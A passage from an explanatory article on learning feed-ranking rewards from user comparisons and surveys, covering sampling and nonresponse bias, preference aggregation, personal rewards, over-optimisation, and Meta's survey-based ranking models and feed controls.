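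Preferences can also change quickly. In March 2023, only 38% of adults under 30 preferred an algorithmic feed, so a platform that still relied on comparisons from that year would underestimate how much its young users like the algorithm. The polls on feeds all asked American adults about types of feed in the abstract, and someone who says she prefers chronological order may change her mind when she sees the two feeds side by side.

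### Reweighting the answers

A platform that knows its raters are unrepresentative can correct for this after they have answered. In poststratification, it sorts the raters into groups, finds the result within each group, and averages the results according to each group's share of the user base:

estimate = Σ (group's share of the user base × result among the group's raters)

Suppose 65% of heavy users and 40% of light users prefer feed A, and heavy users make up 70% of the raters but only 30% of the user base. The 30% figure is realistic, since YouGov finds that 28% of American social media users are heavy users, defined as those who spend at least two hours a day on social media.

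| | Heavy users | Light users | Share who prefer feed A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters before weighting | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 57.5% |
| Reweighted to match the user base | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5% |

Feed A wins the raw count, and feed B wins after reweighting, although nobody has changed an answer.

To fit a reward model in the same way, the platform multiplies each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by the rater's group's share of users divided by that group's share of raters. Each answer gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 if it comes from a heavy user and 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 if it comes from a light user.

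With 1,000 raters, reweighting raises the margin of error from about 3 points to about 4, because 300 light users now stand for 70% of the user base. Since 47.5% is only 2.5 points below an even split, the platform could not be confident that B had won. It would need about 2,600 raters in the same proportions, or fewer if it recruited a larger share of light users.

Using more groups makes this worse. Six age bands, four levels of use and fifty countries make 1,200 groups, so a panel of a thousand would average less than one rater per group. Statisticians often respond with multilevel regression, which estimates each group's answer partly from the answers of similar groups, and then apply the same weights. For a group with no raters, the estimate comes entirely from other groups. If no Indonesians over 70 have compared the feeds, their estimate depends on the assumption that they differ from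 younger Indonesians as older people elsewhere differ from younger ones.

### When the people who answer are unusual within their group

Poststratification assumes that the light users who answered resemble the light users who didn't. A small departure from this can reverse the result. Suppose 2.4% of the light users who prefer A answer the survey, compared with 2% of those who prefer B. The share of light users' answers that favour A is then

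(0.4 × 2.4) / (0.4 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 2) = 44%

instead of the true 40%. If response doesn't depend on preference among heavy users, the reweighted total is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 44.4% = 50.6%, and A wins. The platform has exactly the right proportion of light users but the wrong light users. A million more answers would only make it surer of the wrong winner.

The platform can learn almost nothing about the size of this error from the answers alone. If 2% of light users respond and 44% of them choose A, the true share who prefer A could be anywhere from 0.9%, if all the nonrespondents prefer B, to 98.9%, if they all prefer A. To narrow this range, the platform has to make an assumption or get more people to answer. For example, it could offer a random subset of users five dollars to respond. If the offer raises the response rate from 2% to 20% and the share choosing A falls from 44% to 41%, then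 fewer of the more reluctant users prefer A, and the share may be even lower among those who still don't answer.

#### Correcting satisfaction surveys at Google

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google tried to correct a similar error in a large recommender (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). The system showed surveys to users at random, asking how satisfying they had found a recently consumed item. Users answered about 2% of the surveys, and were more likely to answer when they were satisfied. Satisfied users are therefore overrepresented in the data if a model learns only from these answers.

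They correct for nonresponse with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by 1 divided by the estimated probability that the user would respond. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding gets a weight of 100, so it represents that person and 99 similar people who didn't respond. An answer from someone with a 4% chance gets a weight of 25. Poststratification does much the same thing with a few broad groups, but here a neural network estimates a separate probability for every survey from features of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day. The researchers trained the same network to predict satisfaction at the same time.

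Since so few people respond, a network can be right 98% of the time by always predicting no response. The researchers therefore trained the part that predicts responses on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true rate. They also limited the weights, because one person with a 0.01% chance of responding would otherwise count as much as a hundred people with a 1% chance. The limits were the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted probabilities. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, for example, every weight would lie between 33 and 100. The limits make the estimates steadier but leave some of the bias.

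In a test on answered surveys, the corrected model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to respond and did no worse for the rest. The test can't show how well the model predicts the satisfaction of people who never answer, because there are no answers from them to check its predictions against.

The live test is more informative. Ranking with the corrected predictions significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was largest in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, and the group with the highest rate did slightly worse. This is the pattern to expect if the old model had favored frequent responders over everyone else. However, the researchers formed the groups by sorting users' cookies into random buckets, whose response rates differ partly by chance. The overall improvement is therefore stronger evidence than the differences between groups.

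Christakopoulou and colleagues' correction has the same weakness as poststratification, at a finer level. It works if, among people with similar input features in the network, those who respond are as satisfied as those who don't. But a user's mood can affect both her satisfaction and her willingness to fill in a form, and the network has no feature for mood.

#### Testing a new feed

Nonresponse can also mislead a platform that tests a new ranking by randomly assigning users to it and surveying them afterwards. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that randomization does not remove the bias, because the new ranking can change who answers. Suppose half of all users are satisfied with each of two rankings. Under the old one, 4% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users respond, so 67% of the answers are favourable. Under the new one, satisfied users respond at the same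 rate, but dissatisfied users are so fed up that only 1% of them respond, so 80% of the answers are favourable even though no more users are satisfied.

*USM* (2024) describes another correction for response bias in a live recommender, and adjusts the measurement as well as the model. The correction reduced survey complaints about sexual content by 1.44% on the ordinary measure and by 3.9% on a measure that also accounted for who responds.

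### Counting people or counting hours

Reweighting to the user base gives every user equal weight, but a platform could weight people by how long they spend in the app. Suppose heavy users spend three hours a day in the app and light users spend half an hour. Heavy users then account for 30% of people but 72% of hours, and weighting by hours gives feed A 0.72 × 65% + 0.28 × 40% = 58%, close to the raw figure of 57.5%. A platform that surveys people at random moments of use and never reweights the answers also weights them by hours, even if it doesn't intend to.

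The argument for weighting users' comparisons by their hours of use is that the feed affects heavy users more. If a change makes each hour slightly worse, a person who spends three hours a day on the feed loses six times as much as one who spends half an hour.

But a feed influences how many hours people spend on it. If the platform adopts feed A and the people who prefer it stay longer, they will have more votes in the next round, even if nobody's preferences have changed. People who decide on reflection to use the platform less would also lose influence. When Nora cuts her use from forty hours a month to ten, she loses three-quarters of her vote. Counting hours therefore brings back some of the engagement ranking that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

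Weighting by hours would also favour particular political views. In a poll covered in Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026), 57% of Americans who spent five or more hours a day on social media ranked democracy as the best form of government, compared with 73% of those who spent less than an hour. Each person in the first group would count at least five times as much as each person in the second when the platform decides how to rank political posts.

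Counting people equally seems the better default, though it still leaves out everyone who has quit. If quarrels drove a tenth of users away last year, those who remain will seem more tolerant of quarrels than the original users were. The platform could include some of the people who left by surveying them when they close their accounts.

### When a perfect sample disagrees

Suppose every user answers carefully and honestly, and 60% favour feed A by 2 units of reward while 40% favour feed B by 4 units. A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B has the higher average reward. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 2% of the time. The pooled share is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 2%, or about 54%, so a single reward model fitted to everyone's answers ranks A first.

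B's supporters lose because the model measures the strength of a preference only by how consistently people choose, and that consistency can't exceed 100%. A person who favours B by 4 units already picks it 98% of the time, so favouring it by 8 units would raise that only to 99.97% and hardly affect the total.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, calculate how much each person influences a model fitted to everyone's comparisons. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the differences between the compared options follow a bell curve. The fitted feature weights are then proportional to an average of people's own feature weights, in which each person counts in proportion to her average p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is her probability of choosing the first option. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a person who is evenly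 split, 0.105 if her rewards for the two options differ by 2 units and 0.018 if they differ by 4, so the fit gives the most influence to people who can hardly decide and almost none to those who are certain.

Whether this is a fault depends on the platform's goal. Aouad and colleagues want to maximize average utility, as economists often do. Someone who believes in majority rule would be content with A, since 60% of users prefer it. Averaging also requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and estimates of that strength depend on how noisy each person's choices are assumed to be. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If careful readers are more common among B's supporters, the average will overstate how strongly B's supporters prefer it.

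#### The Sign Estimator

The usual method fits scores to match the proportion of people who choose each option. Aouad and colleagues instead fit scores to predict the more popular option in as many comparisons as possible. The margin doesn't matter, so a pair that splits 51 to 49 counts the same as one that splits 99 to 1. This makes the scores harder to compute, because a small change in them usually changes no predictions. The researchers therefore replace the abrupt switch from wrong to right with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen.

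The method provably orders options by their average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes something more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. More people then choose the option with the higher average. But the method learns slowly. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error can take eight times as many comparisons.

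To test the method, the researchers had a language model imitate 200 real people, using each person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, the model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer the first. This let the researchers measure the angle between the fitted weights and the true average of the simulated people's weights, where 0° means the two have the same proportions and 90° means they are unrelated. With 200,000 comparisons, the usual fit was off by 63° and the Sign Estimator by 41°. The Sign Estimator also reduced the share of pairs that the fitted model put in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%.

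The simulated people's tastes were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its guarantee doesn't apply. But all the choices were simulated, and the options were chatbot answers instead of feeds.

The Sign Estimator would also fail in the example of the two feeds. Because 54% of choices favour A, it would rank A first, as the usual fit does. Tastes in the example are lopsided, with a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority. Many disputes about feeds plausibly follow this pattern. For example, most people may slightly enjoy jokes about a religious group while its members strongly dislike them.

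#### What one answer per person cannot show

No method could get this example right from pooled answers alone. If everybody in a population favoured A by 0.14 units, they would also choose A 54% of the time, but in that population A would be better on average. The platform would get identical data from both populations, so any rule that picks B for the first would wrongly pick B for the second.

The platform can tell the two populations apart if it asks each person more than once. If everyone makes two comparisons between feeds that differ in the same way, people in the divided population give the same answer both times in 86% of cases, because each person has a firm preference. People in the nearly indifferent population do so in only 50% of cases. The platform therefore needs to record who gave each answer, and should ask each person several questions even if that means recruiting fewer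 people.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies the same difficulty for methods that skip the reward model and train a system directly on comparisons. It concludes that serving the average user requires some information about who made each comparison, and that even a little of this information improves the result. But it also proves that no direct training objective can both reach the best result and use the data efficiently, even with answers from every type of user on every pair.

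Population-proportional alignment, another proposal from 2025, is meant to give each opinion influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it, rather than pick a single winner. In the example, the system would show feed A about 60% of the time and feed B about 40%. This protects minorities from being outvoted on every question and limits what a small organised group can gain by answering dishonestly. But if the platform mixes the feeds without regard to who sees which, it will often show people the one they like less.

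### A separate reward for each user

The platform can give feed A to the people who prefer A and feed B to the people who prefer B, rather than giving everyone the same feed. In the example, this helps much more than combining the votes in a better way. The table shows people's average gain or loss compared with giving everyone feed B.

| What the platform shows | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
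| Feed A to everyone | −0.4 |
| A random 60:40 mix | −0.24 |
| Feed B to everyone | 0 |
| Each person's preferred feed | 1.2 |

It is hard to get enough answers from each person. Suppose Nora's true weight on the share of hostile posts is −3, and the platform shows her pairs of feeds whose shares differ by 0.8, which are about the most informative. Even for this single feature, the platform needs about 20 comparisons to estimate her weight with a standard error of 1, and about 80 to reduce the standard error to 0.5. At three minutes each, 80 comparisons take four hours. If she instead answers once a month after trying both feeds, they take almost seven years.

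The platform can reduce the work by starting from the average user and adjusting as Nora answers. Suppose the average weight is −3 and users' weights vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Nora's first 20 answers give an estimate of −5, with a standard error of 1. Her answers and the average are then equally informative, so the best guess is halfway between them, at −4. If she answers 80 questions in total and they still give −5, her answers count for four-fifths of the best guess, which moves to −4.6.

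Another compromise is to divide people into a few types. Aouad and colleagues tried this with five answers from each simulated user. A model with two types did better than the usual pooled fit, but models with three and five types did worse than the one with two. The researchers suggest that splitting the data left too little for each type, or that the fitting procedure settled on a poor solution. The Sign Estimator, which ignores who gave each answer, did better than all of these models.

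A platform could also guess a person's type from her behaviour, but this would group Nora and Omar together because they read the same quarrels. It would then give both the average of what they want, which suits neither.

Personal rewards also remove most of the incentive to lie. When everyone's answers feed into one model, a campaigner can try to change what strangers see by claiming to prefer her own side's posts. If her answers affect only her own feed, she has no reason to ask for anything she doesn't want.

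But most people will never answer enough questions to have a reward of their own. If 2% of users respond, the other 98% will get a feed based on the average of those who did, with adjustments for behaviour. Correcting that average matters most for the people who didn't respond.

Some decisions also affect people other than the user reading the feed. The Twitter users in the audit objected less to attacks on the other political side than to attacks on their own, so separate rewards would give each side more of the attacks it tolerates. The targets have an interest in how widely those attacks spread, even if the posts never appear in their own feeds, but a comparison records only the reader's preference.

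## Using the learned reward to rank a live feed

To use a reward model, a platform has to turn a few thousand people's judgements into a ranking of billions of posts, nearly all of which those people have never seen. The live systems that companies have described in detail use ratings of single posts or videos rather than comparisons of feeds, but most of the engineering would be the same.

### From a few answers to every post

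The usual procedure is as follows.

1. The platform shows a one-question survey to a random sample of users, usually about something they have just seen.
2. It trains a model to predict the answers from signals it already records for every user and post.
3. It multiplies the predicted answer by a weight and adds it to the ranking formula.
4. It gives the new formula to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else.
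5. It goes on asking, and retrains the model on the new answers.

Facebook announced a system of this kind in May 2019. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that the company asked people which posts were worth their time and looked for signs that someone would find a link worthwhile. It combined these signs with the type of post, its source and the engagement it had received. Facebook also asked some people to name their closest friends. It found that close friends tend to appear in the same photos and check in at the same places, and used such patterns to guess who everyone else's close friends were. The company extended the "worth your time" predictions to photos and videos in August 2019, and Meta still lists them among the predictions it uses to order posts on Facebook.

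The weight in step 3 determines how much the answers affect the ranking. Under Twitter's 2023 formula, the quarrel in the earlier example scored about 0.18 and the news report about 0.15. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the report worth her time and a 30% chance for the quarrel. If this prediction has a weight of 0.05, the quarrel still ranks higher, by 0.20 to 0.18. If the weight is 0.2, the report ranks higher, by 0.29 to 0.24.

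Predictions of users' survey answers are often weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such predictions. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak will be wrong about many single posts, but they can still improve the feed as a whole when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions will have predictions averaging about 2.7 SD above the mean, and people's answers about those posts will average 0.2 × 2.7, or roughly 0.5 SD, above the mean.

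The wording of a survey question limits what a platform can learn from it, however well the platform predicts the answers. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" is a low bar and that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Facebook Reels and the interest survey

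Meta's User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model helps rank short videos on Facebook Reels. The company described it in a 2025 paper and a January 2026 engineering post. Every day Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then converts each to a yes or no to reduce noise.

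Facebook's main ranker is a large model that predicts many kinds of behaviour. UTIS is a small layer on top of it that takes these predictions, along with some further features of the user and the video, and outputs the probability that the video satisfies the user. Thousands of answers a day would be too few to train a large ranker from scratch, but the small layer only has to learn how the existing predictions relate to people's answers.

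Meta had previously used rules of thumb to identify users' interests. When those rules marked a video as a true interest, users agreed 48.3% of the time. UTIS raised this figure, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised recall, the share of matching videos that it finds, from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched people's interests.

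| | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Marked correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Marked wrongly | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The earlier rules were barely informative. Marking every video as a match would have given a precision of 39%, and marking none would have been correct for 61% of videos, slightly more than the rules got right. UTIS is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it marks are not matches.

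Meta uses the UTIS score in the final ranking formula to modestly boost videos with high predicted interest and demote those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidates, because a ranker can't promote a video that isn't among the candidates.

In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. These changes are relative, so if 40% of ratings had been high before, about 42% would be high afterwards. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. The change in ratings is the most relevant result because it comes from people's new answers rather than the model's predictions.

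### Asking whether people will come back

Another team at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" (*Retentive Relevance*, ICWSM 2026). They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and corrected them for nonresponse. The survey could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped. Separate samples of people answered the "worth your time" question and the interest question that UTIS uses.

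The researchers then tested whether an answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. Their baseline already used 28 days of past behaviour and what the person did that day. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Survey answer added to the baseline | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
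| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Part of its advantage may come from people's attachment to the app, since someone who opens it every morning will probably say "likely" about almost any video. The baseline's record of past behaviour should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. A question that fails to predict who returns can still improve a ranking, as the interest question seems to have done on Reels.

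To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability, p, that a user would say "likely" or "very likely". They left out neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. The final score of a video is then

final score = ordinary score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = ordinary score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the ordinary score otherwise. The numbers α and β set the strength of the adjustment. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.8 gains 0.1, one with a p of 0.5 stays where it was, and one with a p of 0.2 loses 0.09. Predictions above the upper threshold were right 80% of the time, but those below the lower one were right only 60% of the time, which is a good reason to demote the doubtful cases gently.

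In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. Complaints fell more clearly, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such a short test can't establish long-run value to users.

Pinterest also surveys its users. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the company uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems, aiming to improve qualities such as inspiration as well as engagement. A small share of users often produces most of the clicks and likes, which biases engagement data toward their preferences. A random survey can reduce this bias because it also reaches less active users. If no ranker has trained on the answers, they also provide an independent test of ranking quality.

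### What a rating of one video leaves out

Ratings of single items can't show that people want a shorter or more varied feed. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey doesn't account for the rest of the session in which each recommendation appears.

The questions also don't ask for a considered judgement. Nora could truthfully say that a quarrel matches her interests "a great deal" and that she is very likely to come back for more, and still wish she spent her evenings differently. The question about returning is further from reflection than the one about interests, because it asks people to predict their behaviour, not whether they approve of it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of "true satisfaction". They are probably closer to it than clicks are, but ranking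 Nora's feed by an interest survey would show her more quarrels, with greater confidence that she wanted them.

UTIS also relies mainly on predictions of behaviour, so it could hardly distinguish Nora from Omar, the debating coach, unless it also used each person's past answers.

### Replacing the rating with a comparison

A platform could train a similar small layer on comparisons of whole feeds. For each feed a rater saw, it would average the main ranker's predictions across the posts, such as the predicted chance of a like or a reply, and use these averages as the features in the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted weights also give each post a score, which can enter the ranking formula where the survey prediction does now. Features of the whole list, such as repetition, would have to go into the last pass that adjusts the order.

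The way the platform collects answers would change more. It can ask for a rating with one tap after a video, but for a comparison it has to build a second feed, record both lists and get the user to read them. Suppose a rating takes five seconds and a comparison takes three minutes. Collecting 60,000 answers, about as many as Bakhshi and colleagues collected for each question, would take 83 hours of people's time for ratings and 3,000 hours for comparisons. At $20 an hour, the comparisons would cost $60,000, a small sum for a company like Meta even if it repeated them every month.

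The harder problem is getting typical users to take part, since most already ignore one-tap surveys and paying people may attract an unusual group. Comparisons based on two weeks with each feed would also slow down testing, because each user would need four weeks to try both. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

A platform could therefore train models on ratings, which cost little to collect, and use comparisons only to weight the models' predictions. The models might predict whether a post matches a user's interests and whether it is worth her time. Comparisons would determine how much each of these predictions counts relative to predicted likes, replies and watch time. A few thousand comparisons might be enough to estimate ten such weights, but learning every quality of a post from comparisons would take far more. Employees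 mostly choose these weights now, so even this limited use of comparisons would give users a say in an important decision.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a bad feed. The ranker picks the posts with the highest predicted scores, which include those the model overrates most. The result is over-optimisation, where the feed's predicted score keeps rising while people like the feed less.

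Suppose a platform has 1,700 candidate posts for a user's feed, and 2% of them, or 34, are a new kind of bait. The model predicts a 90% chance that she would approve of each bait post, but the true chance is 20%. Its predictions for the other posts are correct, and about 17 of those also have a 90% chance. On a random sample of candidates, the model overestimates approval by an average of only 1.4 percentage points, so it will look very accurate in an ordinary test. But the ranker fills the feed from the 51 posts with the highest predicted approval, and she would approve of only (34 × 20% + 17 × 90%) / 51, or 43%, of them.

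The problem gets worse as people who write posts learn what ranks well. If bait grows to 4% of the candidates, the rate among the top posts falls to about a third, even though the model hasn't changed.

Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the Atari game Pong and collected human judgements only at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies. The early judgements had not covered this style of play, and there were no later ones to correct the mistake.

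#### Testing on what the ranker picks

Platforms should test a reward model on judgements it was not trained on, including some about posts that the new ranker puts at the top. In the example, a few dozen answers about top posts would reveal a problem that thousands of answers about random posts would not. Meta's live test of UTIS was this kind of check, because participants rated videos that the new ranking had chosen for them.

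The natural way to check a reward learned from feed comparisons is to ask people to choose between unlabeled feeds from the old and new formulas. A platform could do this each time it raises the weight on the learned reward. Suppose 54% of people prefer the new feed at a weight of 0.1, 57% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. The platform should stop at 0.2, even though the predicted reward rose at every step. It would need about 4,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as slight as 52%.

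Platforms can also use a second judge that works differently from the first. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Meta's newest controls, in which a small model decides whether a video matches an interest the user has asked for. Twice a week, a separate AI model checks a sample of the videos that users saw for such interests. In the latest round, it rated 87.2% of them as on topic. It agreed with human labels in 93–98% of test cases, so some of its off-topic ratings were wrong. It also checks only the topic, so it can pass a video that is bait.

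#### Fresh answers and limits on change

New answers let the model learn about bait that did not exist when the platform first trained it. The platform should also ask about some posts that the ranker would not have chosen. If it only surveys people about posts they see, and the model scores local news too low, local news will rarely appear and the model will get few answers that could correct the error.

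Limiting the reward's influence reduces the damage from any remaining mistakes. In Bakhshi and colleagues' formula, a video with a predicted probability of 0.99 gets no larger a boost than one with 0.77, so pushing the prediction to an extreme gains nothing. Bait with a predicted probability of 0.9 would still get the boost, but that would not lift an otherwise unappealing post to the top. Guo and colleagues instead limit repetition with a system that counts how much a user has recently seen on each topic and promotes the topic less as the count rises. Updating the count in real time and adjusting the limits reduced their measure of flooding by 15.4%.

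### When a preferred feed lowers usage

None of these checks helps if a company doesn't want to ship the feed that people prefer. As the Partnership on AI points out, engagement closely matches product and business goals. A feed that helped Nora spend fewer hours scrolling would leave the company less time to show her ads.

There is evidence of such conflicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Americans tend to say they prefer chronological feeds, but these results don't show that people used the apps less because the feeds served them better. The chronological feed also increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook, and people may have spent less time there because they found the feed dull.

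Meta's new controls, which let people request videos that match their interests, offer a closer test. Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had requested, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each requested video and skipped more of them within three seconds. The comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that ranking by watch time would show people less of what they ask for.

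However, several companies have found that a better feed eventually increases engagement. Facebook stopped using some measures of quality, including those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's within three months. In the UTIS and Retentive Relevance tests, engagement increased without a long wait, along with higher survey scores or fewer complaints.

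These successes probably make the conflict look smaller than it is. Companies are more likely to launch and publicise changes that raise both satisfaction and use, and Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one, but not all, of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. A company that chooses questions by how well they predict retention will keep those that fit its commercial interests.

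The evidence therefore supports longer tests, since a two-week trial would have favoured Facebook's clickbait. It gives less reason to expect a company to adopt a feed that people prefer because it takes less of their time, since such a feed would lower usage after two years as well as after two weeks. A company could decide before each test how much usage it will give up, for example by launching any feed that 55% of users prefer in a blind comparison unless time spent falls by more than 5%. Otherwise its managers will choose between users' answers and revenue after seeing how much revenue the feed would lose, and they will usually choose revenue.

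### Telling the feed what to show

Users can also tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey. In 2022, Meta introduced buttons to show more or less of a kind of post (*New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*), and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting users review a list of interests the system has inferred, and add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

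Guo and colleagues explain how Meta's system turns such a request into recommendations. Suppose Nora adds "birdwatching". The system stores it separately from the interests it has inferred, so later inferences can't silently delete it. It searches for matching videos and adds them to the usual candidates. Since Nora has no history with birdwatching, the ranker would normally place these videos low, so the system temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few places for them near the top. It then adds her reactions to her ordinary record.

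Instagram users saw a matching video on the same day for an average of 79.6% of the interests they added. A randomized experiment then removed parts of the system one after another. Removing the search for matching videos reduced same-day delivery by 13.7 percentage points, removing the reserved places reduced it by 11.1, and removing the raised scores reduced it by 8.7. A platform that only adjusted its ranking formula would therefore lose much of the effect.

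People also use the list to correct wrong inferences from their behaviour. They rated about 88.5% of the interests shown to them as accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that they had viewed such posts without being interested in them. In another 29% of cases, they had since lost interest.

These controls may attract few users. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Some participants doubted that people who don't press buttons would write to an assistant, though typing a sentence may be easier than searching through settings. One platform had raised participation up to tenfold with changes such as prompts and more visible controls.

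#### When instruction and behaviour conflict

Suppose Nora tells Facebook to stop showing her political quarrels, then reads one that a friend has shared. The system must weigh her instruction against her behaviour. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines users' instructions with existing signals, so users are unsure when an instruction might lose its effect.

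Meta's system gives instructions priority over behaviour in some respects. Reading one quarrel can't put quarrels back on Nora's list of interests, but the ranker may still show her related videos for other reasons. When Guo and colleagues also demoted videos similar to a rejected interest, same-day reappearances of rejected interests fell by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, so that filter had been letting a fair number through. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that new interests also get extra weight only for a limited period. After that, the ranking of Nora's birdwatching videos depends largely on her predicted behaviour.

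Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause should last until its stated end or until the user changes it. Someone who spends two weeks reading about a friend's possible illness may not want the subject to return after the friend gets good news, and shouldn't have to avoid every article about it to keep it out of their feed. For softer requests, such as "show less", the feed could still adapt to the user's behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and the largest ones must offer an option that does not rely on profiling, but Trattner finds no general right to a full reset in European law.

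Behaviour also deserves some weight. People ask for feeds that they then ignore, and an instruction typed in irritation after one bad post may be no more considered than a click. If Nora skips every birdwatching video, the system may have misunderstood her, perhaps by showing rare parrots when she wanted walks near her town. Her skips can help the system choose which videos to try next, but they don't show that she has given up on birdwatching.

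A reasonable rule would let a user's behaviour guide how the platform carries out an instruction, but not whether it does. If Nora's behaviour keeps conflicting with her instruction for weeks, the platform can ask her to compare a feed that follows the instruction strictly with one that follows her recent behaviour.
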